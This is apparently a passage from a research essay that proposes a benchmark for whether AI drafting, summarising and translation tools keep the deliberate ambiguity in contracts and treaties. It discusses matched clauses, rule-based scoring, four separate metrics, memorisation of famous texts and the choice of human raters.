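A tool with an AUC of 0.75 can still be wrong about most of the contracts it flags. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 contracts will end in a dispute. The tool might flag 14 of them along with about 330 of the other 980, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged contracts, not three-quarters, would end in a dispute. It would still help a lawyer decide which contracts to read first.

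Disputes are an imperfect sign of ambiguity. Wen and colleagues concluded that changing facts and conflicting reports caused most of the disputes they studied, and their best model barely beat guessing when it predicted disputes from the rules. Their models were much better at settling disputes that had already begun, and the best one matched the market's official vote in about 90 per cent of 259 cases. A test of preservation should not reward this skill at choosing one answer. A dispute also doesn't prove that the drafters made a mistake. Israel and Jordan quarrelled over a question about water that their treaty left open, but without that open wording they might not have had a treaty.

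### A proposal: the same words with different histories

What follows is a proposal for a test of whether drafting tools keep deliberate ambiguity.

The test would use matched clauses whose history the researchers know. For the supply contract, a set might look like this:

| Clause | What the file shows | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment "within 30 days of delivery" | The companies could not agree on dispatch or arrival, and both lawyers accepted in writing that the date was open | Both readings survive |
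| The same words | The companies agreed on arrival, and a typist failed to use the defined term | The tool corrects the clause or flags it |
| Payment "within 30 days of arrival at the Buyer's warehouse" | Nobody disputed the date | The clause keeps its one reading, with no flag |

The open clause and the mistaken one have identical wording, so a tool that silently edits them cannot get both right without using the file. A tool given only the contract can still do well by leaving "delivery" unchanged and asking about it. Running the test with and without the file would show how much the history helps each tool.

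Researchers can find some deliberate ambiguities in public records, such as the water annex to the treaty between Israel and Jordan. Contract negotiations are usually confidential, so researchers could stage their own. They could give pairs of lawyers conflicting instructions and a good reason to sign, record the talks, then ask each lawyer privately what the wording meant and what the other side thought it meant. This would cost more than asking a model to write ambiguous clauses, but it would provide evidence of what both sides knew.

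Planted errors need equal care. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI systems that review research papers, had a model insert contradictions for the systems to find. People who examined 50 of these judged that 34 per cent did not fit with the neighbouring sentences, which should have made them easier to spot. All the systems did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. A drafting test should therefore include genuine errors, such as the rent formula in MonSolar and treaty mistakes that governments later corrected.

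Texts assumed to be clean need checking too. For their contract benchmark, Roy Choudhury and colleagues asked three language-processing specialists to review a quarter of the planted flaws, and the specialists confirmed over 98 per cent of them. That figure doesn't measure flaws already present in the original contracts, which the benchmark counted as clean. Lawyers should check the originals for such flaws before anyone scores a tool's warning as a false alarm.

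Each tool would then perform three tasks:

- Editing: put the text into plainer English.
- Summarising: explain the agreement to a minister or a chief executive in 150 words.
- Translation into a language in which a human translator has managed to keep the readings.

Every test text should also contain clumsy phrases unrelated to the ambiguity. A tool that leaves them untouched has not done the editing task, even if it preserves the ambiguity.

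### Writing rules for each clause

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for the scoring. It contains 3,456 examples that most leading translation systems get wrong, each with a human translation and rules describing what a correct translation must do. A language model checks each translation against these rules. The human translation must also pass, which shows that the task is possible.

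One example is an old Latin oracle for a soldier, "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris". Word for word, it means "you will go, you will return, never, in war, you will die". The soldier will return safely if the pause comes before "never", but will never return if it comes after. A correct translation must leave his fate ambiguous. Most of the systems added commas in their German translations that limited the meaning to his never dying in war. The human translator kept both meanings by leaving the commas out.

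A rule for the 22 October clause could require that the tool's output still let an Egyptian official argue that Israel agreed to return, and an Israeli official argue that Israel agreed only to talk. A summary could pass by using ambiguous wording or by explaining both positions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, uses a similar standard. One question is about the reply "Drop the lore man", which can mean either "tell the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer gets full credit only if it gives both meanings.

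Specific rules matter because a model judging overall quality can miss the same thing that the tool missed. Zouhar and colleagues found that the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all the rules on only 37 to 44 per cent of examples, depending on which model checked them. Models asked for a general quality score gave the same translations between 72 and 95 out of 100. These models also tended to favour their own translations, but much less when they had rules to apply. Standard translation metrics can't replace the rules, because they can give a translation a higher score for resolving an ambiguity the same way the reference does.

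The benchmark also suggests that testing a tool with and without human-written rules can help show why it fails. On average, the models that Zouhar and colleagues tested this way passed about 7 per cent of examples without rules, about 90 per cent when they saw the human-written rules before translating, and only 13 per cent when they had to write their own rules first. Some rules practically give away the answer, but the gap still suggests that the models' main difficulty was noticing what needed care.

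A drafting tool should be tested on each task twice, once with ordinary instructions and once after the user has explained which readings the text must still allow. If it succeeds only the second time, it may still suit a treaty secretariat that knows which passages are compromises, but it would be a poor choice for somebody who uploads a contract without knowing its history.

### Four scores, and the tool that never edits

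The test would report four results:

- Readings kept: the percentage of deliberately open clauses that still allow every original reading and no additional one.
- Errors caught: the percentage of mistakes that the tool corrects properly or flags.
- Needless flags: the percentage of clear clauses that it questions.
- New ambiguity: the percentage of clear clauses that have more than one reasonable reading after it has finished.

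A flag on a deliberately open clause does not count as needless, because the user may need to know about the ambiguity, as United Rentals did. If the tool serves several delegations, researchers should also record who would see the flag.

Averaging these results into one number would be a mistake. The next table uses invented figures, and its average scores needless flags and new ambiguity by the percentage of clauses without them.

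| Tool | Readings kept | Errors caught | Needless flags | New ambiguity | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes or flags anything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Changes nothing and flags every clause | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Settles every open clause correctly for a mistake | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Uses some judgment | 70 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 60 |

All four tools average 75, but only the last is useful to someone who doesn't already know which clauses are open. Ranking tools by their lowest result reveals the weaknesses of the other three. This ranking is harsh, and a buyer may reasonably care more about one column than another. A ministry might accept needless flags to keep lost readings rare, while a company checking thousands of routine orders might accept more lost readings to get fewer flags. A buyer who sees all four results can make that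 choice, and a tool can't rank first just by never editing.

The test also needs the clumsy phrases to catch a tool that copies the whole text and flags only the mistakes. Such a tool would get excellent results in every column but fail the editing task, because the text would be no plainer than before.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues want developers to make handling ambiguity an explicit training goal, partly by using existing ambiguity benchmarks to reward models that list the possible meanings. This would probably improve a tool's flags but might not improve its edited text, since a tool can list both meanings of "delivery" in its message and still write "arrival" in the contract. The test therefore has to score the flags and the edited text separately.

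### How the same total can hide a different clause

If a clause's DELTA scores change a lot after an edit, that is a good reason to check whether the edit removed any readings, but unchanged scores are very little evidence that it kept them all.

In its original wording, the factory contract requires the Supplier to report "defects and breakdowns that affect safety". A tool might reverse the nouns, perhaps to put them in alphabetical order, and write "breakdowns and defects that affect safety". Raters decide whether the Supplier must report each of two harmless events: scratched paint and a machine that stops without endangering anyone.

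| Harmless event | Mean before | Disagreement | Mean after | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched paint (a defect) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A safe stoppage (a breakdown) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

In the original, "that affect safety" clearly limits breakdowns but may or may not limit defects. After the edit, it clearly limits defects, and the ambiguity moves to breakdowns. The total score is the same for both versions, even though the Buyer has lost its argument about scratched paint and gained one about harmless stoppages that nobody negotiated.

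A total can also hide a change in one case. Means of 0.3 and 0.7 both give a disagreement of 0.84, although the majority answer has changed from "no" to "yes". Even the mean can stay the same when raters swap answers. If Egyptian raters said yes and Israeli raters said no before an edit, and the answers are reversed afterwards, no overall figure will reveal this very odd change.

Researchers should therefore compare the answers case by case and group by group. They also need to allow for chance, because with 30 evenly divided raters, the mean will typically vary by about 0.09 from one sample to another. Giving some of the original clauses to two separate groups would show how much the results vary when the text stays the same.

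The choice of cases limits what the test can detect. If nobody had thought of the safe stoppage, the factory edit would have looked like a simple loss of ambiguity. Researchers could use a technique from DELTA to find more cases. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5 two policies at a time and asked for events that complied with one and violated the other. Researchers could have a model do the same with the original and edited clauses. Lawyers would then check the suggested cases and add their own.

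### Famous texts

A model's training data may include discussion of the dispute over Resolution 242, and even the official French translation. This helps in ordinary use, but it would make a test based on the resolution a poor predictor of how the tool handles a new communiqué.

A common check is to reword the test questions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded multiple-choice questions and found that two small models became less accurate, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the originals. But in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models sometimes failed on the original question and succeeded on the paraphrase, so a change in either direction may only mean that the model is sensitive to wording.

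Paraphrasing is especially risky here because it can remove the ambiguity being tested. Keeping a clause's structure and changing its subject matter would be safer. A disguised version of the withdrawal clause might require a builder to remove "equipment from plots occupied during the recent works", in an agreement between two landowners who had argued over the word "all". Raters would have to confirm that the disguised clause still allowed both readings.

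If a tool preserves the ambiguity in famous clauses but not in their disguised versions, it is probably relying on memorized text, though the pattern must hold over many pairs because one pair would prove little. Clauses from staged negotiations would be a better test, provided that researchers keep them private and replace them periodically. Similarly, Hall and Paschal plan to test their grader on markets that have not yet closed, so that it cannot have memorized the outcomes.

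### Who should judge the readings

The legal writer Bryan Garner argues in *Ambiguity in Law* that disagreement alone does not make a text ambiguous. Some raters will misread a clear sentence, and others will choose the reading that helps their side. But choosing only raters who agree would make every text look clear.

Who should rate the text depends on what the test is for. In an article whose abstract appears in *Cool Forthcoming Article*, Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani asked whether calling a statute ambiguous means that the judge is unsure about it or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. They found that the distinction makes a considerable practical difference. The most relevant readers of a gym's cancellation terms are people who join gyms, while those of a treaty are international lawyers and the officials who would have to carry it out. A panel of the general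 public might miss a reading of the treaty that both foreign ministries took for granted.

For negotiated texts, researchers could recruit lawyers and randomly assign them to advise one party, the other party or neither. Those advising a party would say what they could argue in good faith, and give reasons. The neutral lawyers would judge whether each argument was reasonable, without knowing whether it concerned the original text or the edited one. DELTA's instruction to act as a referee asks instead for the most natural meaning, but a party to a compromise needs to know whether its own reading is still defensible, even if most outsiders prefer the other reading.

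Separate panels of lawyers should judge the original and the edited version, because people who had seen the original might carry its readings over to the edit. A single panel of 30, with ten in each role, would therefore not be enough. For translations, the second panel should work in the language of the translation without seeing the source, since a government's lawyers at home may read only the text in their own language.

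Language models could reduce the cost by trying out cases and checking simple rules, such as whether the word "Egypt" has disappeared. DELTA's simulated raters correlated modestly with human raters, so people should still judge any clause where the model raters disagree and a random sample of those where they all agree. Without the random sample, people would never see a reading that every model overlooked.
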